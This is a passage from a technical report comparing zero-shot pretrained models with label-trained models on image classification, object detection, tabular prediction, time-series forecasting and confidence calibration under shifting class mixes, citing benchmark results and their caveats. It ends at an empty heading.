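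Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, tested more than ten methods with and without the seen classes among the possible answers. One of the best, ALE, learns to score how well a picture's features fit a list of attributes. On a set of animal photographs, it recognised 62.5% of pictures from unseen classes when those were the only options, but 14.0% when the seen classes were added. Its accuracy on the seen classes was then 81.8%. An older method, DAP, fell from 46.1% to 0.0% on the unseen classes. The models had learned to give high scores only to the seen classes, so they assigned most pictures of new animals to those classes.

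Xian and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies because a plain average would hide such a sharp drop. For ALE, the harmonic mean is 2 × 14.0 × 81.8 ÷ (14.0 + 81.8) = 23.9%.

A factory that adds a new type of defect to a working system faces the generalized test, because the system must still detect the old types. RoBERTa had an extreme form of the same weakness on the new voice-assistant app.

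Xian and colleagues also found that many "unseen" animals in the standard test had appeared in ImageNet, which was used to pretrain the network that produced the image features. On new splits without this overlap, ALE's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.5%. Its accuracy hardly changed on a set of bird species where there had been little overlap, so the overlap explains the drop better than some general difficulty of the new splits.

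### Classifying from names with CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP replaced the attribute lists with ordinary language. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks to make each picture's embedding more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts.

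To classify a picture, CLIP embeds the picture and a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", then picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture. This is the last step of a prototypical network, except that each class's prototype comes from a sentence instead of an average of labelled pictures.

The prompt's wording affects accuracy because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has both building cranes and birds called cranes, and a boxer may be a dog or an athlete. Using the template "A photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates raised it by another 3.5.

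With these improvements, CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. This result compares two whole systems, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out about similar comparisons, and CLIP had the larger pretraining set.

A comparison on the same features shows more clearly what the labels add. When Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features with ImageNet's labels, accuracy was 85.4%, nine points above zero-shot CLIP. Across their other datasets, zero-shot CLIP usually trailed the trained classifier by 10 to 25 points. It came within three points on only five datasets, and both versions scored above 90% on all five.

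"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" estimates how many labelled pictures per class a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features needs to match zero-shot CLIP. The median across datasets was 5.4, with a range from under 1 to 184. ImageNet needed 16 per class, or 16,000 labels for its 1,000 classes. On satellite pictures and flower species, one labelled picture per class was enough to beat zero-shot CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP was also weak at counting objects and reading German traffic signs. On a yes-or-no test for tumour tissue in lymph node images, where guessing gets half right, a large CLIP model scored 58.8%.

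CLIP is now an old model. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) lists SigLIP 2 and PE as the state of the art, trained on 5 to 10 billion images. Most companies can't train on that scale, but they can use the finished models. Smaller models of the same kind still perform unevenly across tasks. In *SuperCLIP* (2025), one CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy over 38 datasets ranged from 2.4% to 95.0%, with a median of about 48%, and was below 25% on 12 of them.

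### How often the pretraining data showed the concept

Part of this unevenness is predictable. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) estimated how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, including animals, foods and actions, occurred in the pretraining data. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in which the caption contained its name and an image-tagging model detected it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the same data.

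Accuracy rose by about the same number of points with every tenfold increase in pictures of a concept. As a made-up example, if going from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 adds eight points, the next eight points take another 90,000. The pattern held for each network design and all four pretraining sets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs.

The count might only reflect another factor, such as near-copies of the test pictures in the pretraining data. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets from a pretraining collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell a lot, but the straight-line pattern remained. It also held for models trained only on artificial pictures, where the mix of concepts was very different.

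"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" tested 40 CLIP models on 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts that are rare in web training data, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though larger models had smaller drops. Some of the drop may occur because small brown snakes, for example, are hard to tell apart however often they appear in the training data.

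An experiment by Radford and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained the same network on two equally large collections, one of Flickr photographs and one sampled from their general web collection. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% for the Flickr version and 30.0% for the web version. But the Flickr version scored higher on flowers (48.6% against 21.7%) and birds (19.9% against 4.5%), while the web version scored higher on car models (10.9% against 3.8%). Hobby photographers take many pictures of flowers and birds, so the Flickr version was probably trained on more examples of them.

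Concept counts in the four pretraining sets correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in the others, and switching collections rarely helps. The defects a company wants to detect are likely to be even rarer in these sets, because images of them mostly stay on its servers.

### Finding objects in pictures

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Intersection over union measures the overlap between a predicted box and the true one as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The usual score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100. It measures how precise the detector remains as it finds more of the objects, averaged over classes and over required overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95.

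An open-vocabulary detector takes the names of the objects as text, as CLIP does, so it can run without task labels. Such detectors can now come close to some supervised ones on COCO, the standard set of photographs of common objects. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports a zero-shot AP of 50.0, compared with 50.3 for YOLOv8m, a much smaller detector trained on COCO itself. Labels still help a given model. VLDet, from *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026), rose from 45.8 to 55.9 AP after training on COCO's labels.

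Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested what happens outside such photographs. Several of them work at Roboflow, a company that sells tools for building vision systems and hosts datasets that its users upload. They chose 100 of these datasets, with 564 classes in total, and spent 1,693 hours checking and correcting the labels. The table below gives AP by domain for the best system they tried at each of three levels of labelling, and for a detector trained on a tenth of the labels:

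| Domain | Zero-shot | 10 labelled objects per class | 10% of the labels | All the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 | 38.2 | 55.2 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 | 41.7 | 59.1 |
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 57.0 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 | 32.1 | 52.5 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Other | 18.1 | 32.6 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
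| All | 15.7 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 59.4 |

The zero-shot and ten-object columns show Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, before and after fine-tuning. The 10% column shows YOLOv8m trained in two steps. A first model trains on the labelled tenth of the pictures and labels the rest, then a second model trains on both. The last column shows LW-DETR, a detector trained on all the data. The datasets average about 1,600 pictures each, so a tenth of the labels covers at most 160 pictures on average.

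Zero-shot detection does best on plants and animals, which are common in internet images, and worst on medical images. Industrial datasets gain the most from labels. Ten labelled objects of each class more than triple the score, and the full set raises it to 68.5, the highest in the table. Factory pictures are often easy for a trained detector because the camera and background stay the same, so a pretrained model does poorly on them mostly because its training data didn't include the parts.

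Ten labelled objects per class were enough for YOLOv8n, the smallest model in its family, to beat the best zero-shot detector on the industrial and medical datasets. It scored 23.9 on the industrial datasets and 11.8 on the medical ones, compared with 10.3 and 2.1 for the zero-shot detector. The zero-shot detector was still ahead on the aerial and plants-and-animals datasets.

These figures probably overstate how badly zero-shot detection would work for a typical company. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets where class names alone would not be enough to identify the objects, because the names included acronyms, scientific terms and phrases such as "soft plastic". On 13 other datasets from the same website, with more familiar classes, Grounding DINO scored 49.2 without labelled examples. A company can get a rough idea of how familiar its own classes are by searching the web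 for pictures of them.

### Words, pictures and fine-tuning

Robicheaux and colleagues tried to explain the classes better by writing annotator instructions for each one, with GPT-4o's help, and giving them to two general language models that accept pictures. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 5.4 to 7.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 13.3 to 6.1, and adding example pictures to the prompt raised it only to 9.2. Fine-tuning on the same few examples beat every method that put examples in the input, as it did for text when there were more than a few dozen examples.

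The scoring put the general models at a disadvantage. AP ranks a detector's boxes by confidence, and these models often gave none, so Robicheaux and colleagues set every confidence to 1. They also found that developers had used an easier procedure to score the same models. On the 13 familiar datasets, Qwen's developers had reported an AP of 43.1 after listing only the objects in each picture. With all the classes listed, a 7-billion-weight version scored 30.9. The easier procedure is another closed test, and it removes most of the false alarms that a model would raise on a live camera.

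General models have improved since. Newer Gemini versions beat older ones on the benchmark, and *DetPO* (2026) shows that automatic prompt optimisation can make general models outperform specialist zero-shot detectors on a 20-dataset subset. However, the prompt optimiser could use ten examples per class from each dataset, while the specialists had none.

Fine-tuning with few labels has improved even more. In a 2025 competition on the same 20 datasets, with ten examples per class, the winning team scored 50.1, against 33.3 for fine-tuned Grounding DINO, and 62.3 on the industrial datasets. The team used a detector pretrained on millions of web images, heavily altered the few training images, and added guessed labels for unmarked objects. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) fine-tunes a base model with modest zero-shot results and beats the earlier best results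 on almost all parts of the 100-dataset benchmark. A weak zero-shot score is therefore a poor reason to reject a pretrained detector that the company intends to fine-tune.

Fine-tuning can also waste some of what a model learned in pretraining. *RF-DETR* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO scored almost the same on the 100 datasets whether it was fine-tuned with real class names or just numbers. Le Scao and Rush found a similar result for text in their test with random first names.

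### A waste conveyor and a microscope

Waste sorting involves ordinary objects in unusual condition. *WasteBench* (2026) covers waste on conveyor belts, as litter, in aerial images and in water. It measures AP at a required overlap of 0.5, which is more lenient than the measure in the table above. The best zero-shot detector, OWLv2, averaged 42.4 at the top level of the benchmark's classification of waste and 19.3 one level down. Recognising something as waste was much easier than identifying its type, which sorting requires.

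In the same study, Florence-2, a general vision model, returned at least one box for every object it was prompted to find, even when the object was absent. Qwen3-VL returned an empty list in such cases, which contributed to its higher F1 (0.249 against 0.172). AP would not reveal this difference in behavior. On a belt that is clean most of the time, Florence-2 would produce constant false alarms.

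In medicine, *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025) tested how well pretrained models find cells from text descriptions alone. Grounding DINO had an F1 of 0.04, OWL-ViT 0.03 and the best version of Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.06, where 1 is perfect. When Grounding DINO found real cells, its boxes overlapped moderately with them, so it failed mainly at recognising cells rather than drawing boxes. The study attributes the poor results to differences between everyday photographs and microscope images.

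A clinic would therefore need labels for this kind of task, which are expensive because an expert has to make them. The need for expertise also makes the Roboflow benchmark's medical scores somewhat uncertain. Its datasets were all inspected by hand, but its paper describes checking labels in fields such as medical imaging as a significant challenge, and a detector trained on wrong labels can score well on a test set that shares the mistakes.

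## Comparisons on tables and time series

Banks, shops and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with one row per customer or patient, and in time series such as daily sales. Pretrained models now often beat carefully tuned conventional models on tables of up to 100,000 rows and on the main forecasting benchmarks. Users don't have to train these models, but they still have to collect labeled rows for tables and past values for time series.

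### A network that reads the whole table

Suppose the bank wants to predict which customers will leave within a year. It has a table of 5,000 past customers, whose columns include age, balance and whether the customer left. The usual tool is gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The best-known programs for this are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and engineers usually tune them by trying many combinations of settings.

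TabPFN replaces this with a network that has already learned how to learn from tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how it works:

1. A program invents a table. It draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random noise through it, and takes some points of the network as columns and one as the label.
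2. The program hides the labels of some rows, and a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) learns to predict them from the rest of the table.
3. Training repeats this on about 100 million invented tables, after which the weights stay fixed.
4. The user gives the finished network a real table, with its labelled rows and the new rows. The network returns predictions for the new rows in a single pass.

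The network updates each cell using the other cells in its row, then the cells in the same column of the labelled rows. This is in-context learning with rows in place of sentences. It approximates the Bayes predictor from the theory section, and the invented tables determine what counts as plausible.

TabPFN takes all 5,000 labelled customers as input, and CatBoost would train on the same 5,000. If TabPFN does better, the bank avoids tuning and training a model, but it still has to label just as many rows. Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN with half the rows did as well as the next best method with all of them. For the bank, that would mean labelling 2,500 customers instead of 5,000, which is still far more than a handful.

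### Three seconds against four hours

The usual score for a yes-or-no prediction on a table is ROC-AUC, the chance that a random customer who left gets a higher score than a random customer who stayed. If a model gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two customers who left, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who stayed, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. ROC-AUC needs no cutoff and does not change when leavers become rarer, so it does not measure what share of the customers a model flags will leave.

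Hollmann and colleagues used 29 classification and 28 regression datasets (regression means predicting a number), each with at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. They split each dataset ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and allowed the other methods up to four hours of tuning. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN with default settings averaged 0.939 and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after tuning. The gap was smaller on regression, where untuned TabPFN averaged 0.923 and tuned CatBoost averaged 0.875.

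Rescaling can make small differences look large. If the methods' ROC-AUC on a dataset runs from 0.90 to 0.92, a lead of 0.01 becomes half the rescaled range. The results are good evidence that TabPFN often wins on small tables, but much weaker evidence of how much a company would gain by using it.

### Where conventional models still win

TabPFN now competes with other pretrained models, and their ranking changes every few months. Benchmarks compare models using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives an October ranking on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. TabFM, another pretrained model, had 1,883 points and TabPFN-3 had 1,729. The best conventional entry was RealMLP, a neural network trained on each table separately, with 1,558. LightGBM, tuned and with several versions combined,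 had 1,483, so TabPFN-3 should beat it on about four tables in five.

TabArena contains mostly clean tables of moderate size with randomly chosen test rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. Some have nearly a million rows. In some, the test rows are later than the training rows, and in some they come from whole groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The pretrained models clearly beat the conventional ones on half of the datasets, matched them on another fifth, and clearly lost on 42.

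After controlling for other dataset properties, *Beyond IID* found only two that reliably predicted a loss for pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and test groups that were not in the training data. Their apparent weakness on tables with a time split was mostly due to size, since 57% of those tables had more than 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and tuned neural networks such as RealMLP won on large and grouped tables. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, or helped to build other pretrained models in the test, which makes the losses easier to believe. The conventional models also had only 25 tuning attempts each, so more tuning might have widened their lead.

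Prior Labs released a newer version, TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026. According to its report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still lead on the large, grouped and time-split tables, though by less than before. Below 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-split data. Prior Labs ran these tests itself and gave the TabPFN models a group identifier that the benchmark normally removes from some of the tables. By November, another pretrained model, Kumo-Tabular, had taken the lead on the 103 randomly split tables, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), whose own model came second.

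Results from outside the benchmark community are more even. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional models on twelve medical yes-or-no predictions, such as five-year survival, in groups of 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best conventional model on two tasks and lost on ten, but most of the differences in ROC-AUC were within 0.02. Its median running time was 5.5 times as long. The comparison puts TabPFN at a disadvantage because the researchers picked the best of the twelve conventional models for each task after seeing the results, and they did not use the newest version of TabPFN. Even so, a hospital that already runs LightGBM would have gained too little to justify switching. The paper also lists 21 earlier clinical comparisons. Conventional models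 did better in seven, TabPFN did better in seven, and the results varied by task in the other seven.

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost still beat TabPFN-3, a newer version of TabPFN, on two collections of intensive-care records, with a ROC-AUC of 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on diabetes and heart disease data, but by less than the margin of error.

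### Language models that read rows

A prompted language model can classify a table row without labels if the prompt writes the row out as text, for example "age = 39, education = Bachelor". It relies on general knowledge, such as that a patient with high blood sugar is more likely to have diabetes. The comparison in *Do You Even Need More Data?* covers 32 real tables from fields such as finance and medicine. Without labels, the four larger language models had an average ROC-AUC between 0.65 and 0.71, and the smallest had 0.63. The paper's text and summary table give different scores for TabPFN-3 Plus, a commercial version of TabPFN, with 16 labelled rows (0.753 and 0.732), so a difference of about 0.02 means little here.

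The paper also put labelled rows into the prompts. These are the averages on the 24 older tables:

| Labelled rows | TabPFN-3 Plus | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot predict | 0.733 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.696 | 0.754 | 0.763 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 16 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.779 |
| 32 | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| 64 | 0.845 | 0.801 | 0.792 |

Zero-shot prompting did about as well as a model given between 8 and 16 labelled rows. With 32 rows, TabPFN-3 Plus beat even language models given the same rows, and at 64 it was still improving quickly. Most of these tables have several hundred to 2,500 rows, so a model that used all the rows would probably score higher still. Ding's comparison on business tables supports this, since the trained model usually won with the labels already available. The language models in the table are small or old, and stronger ones should do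 better.

Language models rely on the wording of column names and task descriptions when they make predictions from tables. Replacing the column names with placeholders and removing the task description lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 0.733 to 0.596. Many company databases have column names like "FLG_03", which someone would have to translate first. Free text helps language models. On eight industrial tables with text columns, GPT-4o mini scored 0.687 from the text alone with no labels, while TabPFN-3 Plus and CatBoost were barely above chance with 16 labelled rows (0.539 and 0.543).

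Written rules helped the most. On tables generated by Qwen models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.665 with a task description and 0.862 when the prompt also contained the rules that had produced the labels. A company seldom knows its labeling rules this exactly. If it did, a few lines of code could apply them without error.

One choice in the scoring favours the zero-shot models. The researchers replaced every ROC-AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value, on the grounds that a user could reverse a backwards ranking. But a company needs labels to find out that its ranking is backwards. The same choice probably explains the paper's finding that zero-shot prompting works on simple tables and fails on complex ones. That finding came from artificial tables in which random formulas set the labels and the columns had no meaningful names. Qwen3-14B scored 0.60 on the simplest of these and 0.52 on the most complex.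 Nothing in such a prompt indicates which rows are positive, so the true average should be about 0.5. Blind guesses often score well above or below 0.5 when the formula has five inputs but stay close to 0.5 when it has fifty, so flipping the low scores raises the average more on simple tables and makes the model appear skilled.

### Forecasting without fitting

Time series come with their own labels, because each day's sales are the correct answer to the previous day's forecast. "Zero-shot" therefore has a narrower meaning in forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines it as prediction without estimating any parameters for the target series. To forecast a shop's sales, a statistical method such as ARIMA estimates a few weights from the shop's past sales. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, which were trained on large collections of other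 series, take the same past sales as input and predict the next values without changing their weights. The original Chronos converts the numbers into a fixed vocabulary of tokens and then predicts the next tokens, much as a language model continues a sentence.

The simplest baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, so its forecast for next Monday's sales is last Monday's sales. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon, measured how much other methods reduce the error of this baseline on 100 forecasting tasks in areas such as energy, retail and health. They scored both single forecasts and sets of nine that show the range of likely outcomes, from a value the outcome should fall below 10% of the time to one it should fall below 90% of the time.

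| Method | Fitted to the task? | Lower error, single forecast | Lower error, range of outcomes | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | no | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | no | 30.2% | 42.2% | 1.9 |
| CatBoost | yes | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
| TFT, a neural network | yes | 20.5% | 32.2% | 828.8 |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | yes, to each series | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |
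| Seasonal naive | no | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

On point forecasts, Chronos-2's error was about 23% lower than the statistical ensemble's and 15% lower than CatBoost's. The ensemble crashed on four tasks and received the seasonal naive score for them, which slightly worsened its overall result. *t0* (2026), a competitor's paper, reports that Google's TimesFM-3.0 had taken the lead on the benchmark by September 2026, scoring 48.7% on forecasts of the range of outcomes. New models had raised the top score by little more than a point in a year.

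Statistical methods can still beat zero-shot models on single forecasts. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) compares methods on 25 datasets, again relative to the seasonal naive forecast. AutoTBATS, an automatic method for series with several seasons, had 0.744 of the baseline's error on single forecasts, and the best zero-shot model, Chronos-Bolt, had 0.791. Chronos-Bolt was far better at forecasting the range of outcomes, with 0.624 against 0.860. The zero-shot models tested are older than Chronos-2, but AutoTBATS is worth at least trying for a shop that has strongly seasonal sales and needs one number per day. A shop deciding how much spare stock to hold needs the range.

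### Series the models may have seen

Contamination, which forecasters usually call leakage, is a risk here too, because forecasting benchmarks draw on the same public archives as the pretraining data. Shchur and colleagues rely on developers to declare any overlap. The developers of TimesFM-2.5 declared it for 10% of the tasks, those of Moirai-2.0 for 28% and those of Chronos-2 for none. On tasks with declared overlap, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's score with that of an older model without overlap. Dropping ten affected tasks left the ranking unchanged.

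Leakage can also be indirect, as when the model trained on a neighbouring weather station that recorded the same storms. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) measures direct leakage using daily rainfall. The training files of Chronos contain records from some American rain gauges but not from others in the same national network, and the researchers checked this day by day. Chronos did no better on the gauges it had trained on. Those gauges were harder to forecast, but after adjusting for that, any advantage from training on them was at most about 5% of the model's loss, or 6% if neighbouring gauges count as one.

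A likely reason is that Chronos saw each day of these records only about once. Yang and colleagues planted copies of series in the training data of several models, and most needed 8 to 80 exposures before they forecast those series noticeably better. This result covers only one family of models and one kind of data. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which indirect leakage changed a small network's error by about 12% on average. Even an effect of that size would leave Chronos-2 ahead of the statistical ensemble on fev-bench.

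Testing on new data is another way to check for leakage. *It's TIME* (2026) assembled 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had not used. In the *t0* paper, TimesFM-3.0 leads on these too, with an error on the range of outcomes 46% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tests each model only on dates after its knowledge cutoff, which rules out direct leakage. But new data can be easier or harder to forecast than old data for reasons unrelated to leakage. In the rainfall study, records from after June 2024 were easier to forecast than older ones, and the difference was about twice the gap that the researchers were trying to measure.

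The standard measure also worked poorly on the rainfall data. About 73% of the days were dry, so the best single forecast was usually zero, and Chronos got exactly the same average score as a program that always predicts no rain. A shop with products that sell once a fortnight would have the same problem if it compared forecasting models only by their single forecasts.

### Size, drift and missing variables

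Most tables are small enough for TabPFN. Hollmann and colleagues found that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public collection, have fewer than 10,000 rows. Small medical studies are a natural use. For example, *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a tool that uses TabPFN to predict whether a patient with respiratory failure will do well on non-invasive ventilation. But a bank's table of card payments may have millions of rows, and tuned trees or neural networks are probably the better choice at that size. They also predict much faster. The 2025 version of TabPFN took 0.2 seconds for one row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

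The right test also depends on how the bank will use the predictions. In an example from *Beyond IID*, someone looking for fraud among past transactions can test on random rows, but someone using the same table to stop new fraud must test on later rows, because random ones would overstate how well some models will perform. When customers' behaviour drifts, a pretrained table model is easy to update because the bank only has to replace old rows with recent ones and predict again. But the recent rows still need labels, and the bank has to wait a year to learn whether a customer left within a year.

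Forecasts lose the most accuracy when the model lacks a variable the business knows. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2 with and without such variables on 42 tasks, and including them raised its reduction in error from 40.9% to 47.0%. In single cases from the *t0* paper, planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error on a drugstore chain's daily sales by 43%, and forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut the error on German electricity prices by 51%. But extra variables known in advance made the forecast worse on 11 of 30 tasks, by up to 15%. They also have to line up in time, since shifting the electricity variables by 16 hours roughly doubled the error.

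The length of the history also affects accuracy. With only the latest 64 values, the *t0* model's error rose by 42% on hourly series but by under 4% on daily or slower ones, because 64 days contain several weekly cycles and 64 hours contain fewer than three daily ones. For a newly opened shop, a zero-shot forecaster has no history to extrapolate from.

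## Stress tests of confidence, changing data and wording

Most of the comparisons so far measure accuracy on a fixed test set. A bank that lets its router act without a check also needs to know which answers it can trust, even when an outage changes the mix of messages, a colleague rewrites the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

### From confidence to automatic decisions

A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of its answers right when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

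ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose the bank tests its router on 100 messages and groups them into two bins by confidence. The router is at least 85% confident about 60 of them. Its average confidence on these is 0.95 and it gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

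If the bank sets its confidence threshold at 0.85, the router decides those 60 messages and passes the other 40 to people. Its coverage (the share it decides itself) is 60%, and its error rate on that share is 10%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, but the error rate falls only if the router is right more often when it is more confident, which ECE does not measure. A program that gave every email in Lucca's inbox the most common type and always reported 57% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

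### Calibration on five data sets

Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev's confidence with that of a DeBERTa trained on the full training sets, using 15 bins:

| Data set | Jev's ECE | DeBERTa's ECE | Jev's accuracy on its most confident 80% | DeBERTa's accuracy on its most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (intents) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| HWU64 (intents) | 0.036 | 0.030 | 97.6% | 98.4% |
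| TREC-6 (question type) | 0.042 | 0.021 | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| FPB (financial news) | 0.095 | 0.111 | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.279 | 0.141 | 57.4% | 77.4% |

Jev's confidence is reliable on the intent sets, where it is accurate. On hate speech, it is at least 90% confident on 45.5% of cases but right on only 67.4% of those, while DeBERTa is that confident on 54.1% and right on 84.2% of those. A moderation team that acted on all these answers would expect at most one error in ten, but would get about one in three from Jev and one in six from DeBERTa. On financial news, Jev has a slightly lower ECE than DeBERTa but makes more than twice as many errors on the 80% of cases where each model is most confident.

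Training on labels does not guarantee good calibration. With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, DeBERTa classified 82.0% of messages correctly, but its average confidence was only 31.7%, so a 90% threshold would have sent most messages to people unnecessarily. The likely cause is the short training schedule, which also limited its accuracy with 1,000 labels.

Vendors' training for decisions has mixed effects on calibration too. Nimble-9B, an open typed decision model, consists of the language model Qwen3.5-9B and a small set of added weights, so any difference between Nimble and Qwen comes from the decision training. That training lowered ECE by 4.2 points on HWU64 but raised it by 9.6 points on financial news, where Nimble labelled half of the neutral sentences as positive. Jev's probabilities can also be inaccurate for rare classes. Tang and Zheng describe a study of crash reports in which Jev's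 probabilities implied a rate of 4.8%, while human coders found 2.7%. Recalibration on labelled data cut the error by a factor of 3.3.

Confident errors are the hardest to catch because a confidence threshold never flags them for checking, and a second model may miss them too. Rao and Callison-Burch found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) that when Jev was most confidently wrong about written answers, 96% of language models' verdicts matched Jev's.

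### When the mix of messages changes

An outage that raises complaints from one message in ten to four in ten is a label shift if the complaints themselves read the same as before. Iqbal and colleagues simulated such shifts in five steps:

1. Save each system's probabilities for every test example, and set its threshold so that it decides 80% of a separate labelled set.
2. Draw a new class mix at random, centred on the mix in the training data.
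3. Draw test examples, with repeats allowed, until the sample has the new mix.
4. Recalculate ECE and the error rate above the old threshold.
5. Compare the ECE with that of a sample drawn with the old mix, because resampling alone can raise ECE by up to 1.4 points.

Jev and DeBERTa differed only slightly in how they responded to moderate shifts. Over the 50 mixes chosen for the main test, the difference was statistically significant only on financial news, where Jev's ECE rose by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's and its error rate above the threshold by 2.5 points more. Even that result depended on which mixes were drawn. Over 2,000 mixes, the average difference in ECE was 0.4 points on financial news and at most one point on any data set. Most of Jev's calibration error under shift was already present before the shift.

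A bank faces only one mix at a time, though, and a single mix can be much worse than the average. On financial news, the worst of 200 mixes raised the error rate above the threshold by 12.4 points for Jev, 5.9 for DeBERTa and 17.7 for the word-count model. Under much stronger shifts, Jev's ECE rose more than DeBERTa's on all five data sets, for example by 2.5 points against 0.7 on hate speech. The word-count model, which also learned from labels, deteriorated more than Jev on two of the five, so training on labels is not enough to protect a model from such shifts.

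If the bank knows the old and new mixes, it can correct the probabilities. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a message might have had a 50% chance of being a complaint before the outage. Complaints get 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 2, and everything else gets 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.33. The corrected chance of a complaint is 2 ÷ 2.33, or 86%.

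Usually the bank does not know the new mix, but it can estimate it from unlabelled messages. It starts with a guess, corrects the probabilities, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess settles. A trained classifier takes the old mix from its training labels. Jev has none, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on earlier messages. They compared this label-free correction with one that also adjusts the confidence for each class to fit labelled examples. These are Jev's average ECEs under moderate shift:

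| Correction | Financial news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.271 |
| Without labels | 0.089 | 0.254 |
| With labels | 0.038 | 0.071 |

The ECE on financial news rose to 0.172 when Iqbal and colleagues gave the label-free correction the true old class mix instead of Jev's average prediction. Jev gives the neutral class 41.0% of its probability on average, but 59.5% of the sentences are neutral, so the correction adjusts for this standing bias as if the class mix had shifted.

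The labelled correction used 775 financial sentences and 1,921 social media posts. Both numbers are above DeBERTa's crossover budget for the task, so a company that had collected these labels to repair Jev's confidence could have trained a more accurate classifier with them. Iqbal and colleagues also note that their simulation is optimistic, because customers in a real outage write about new things and the corrections can then fail.

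### The full list of options

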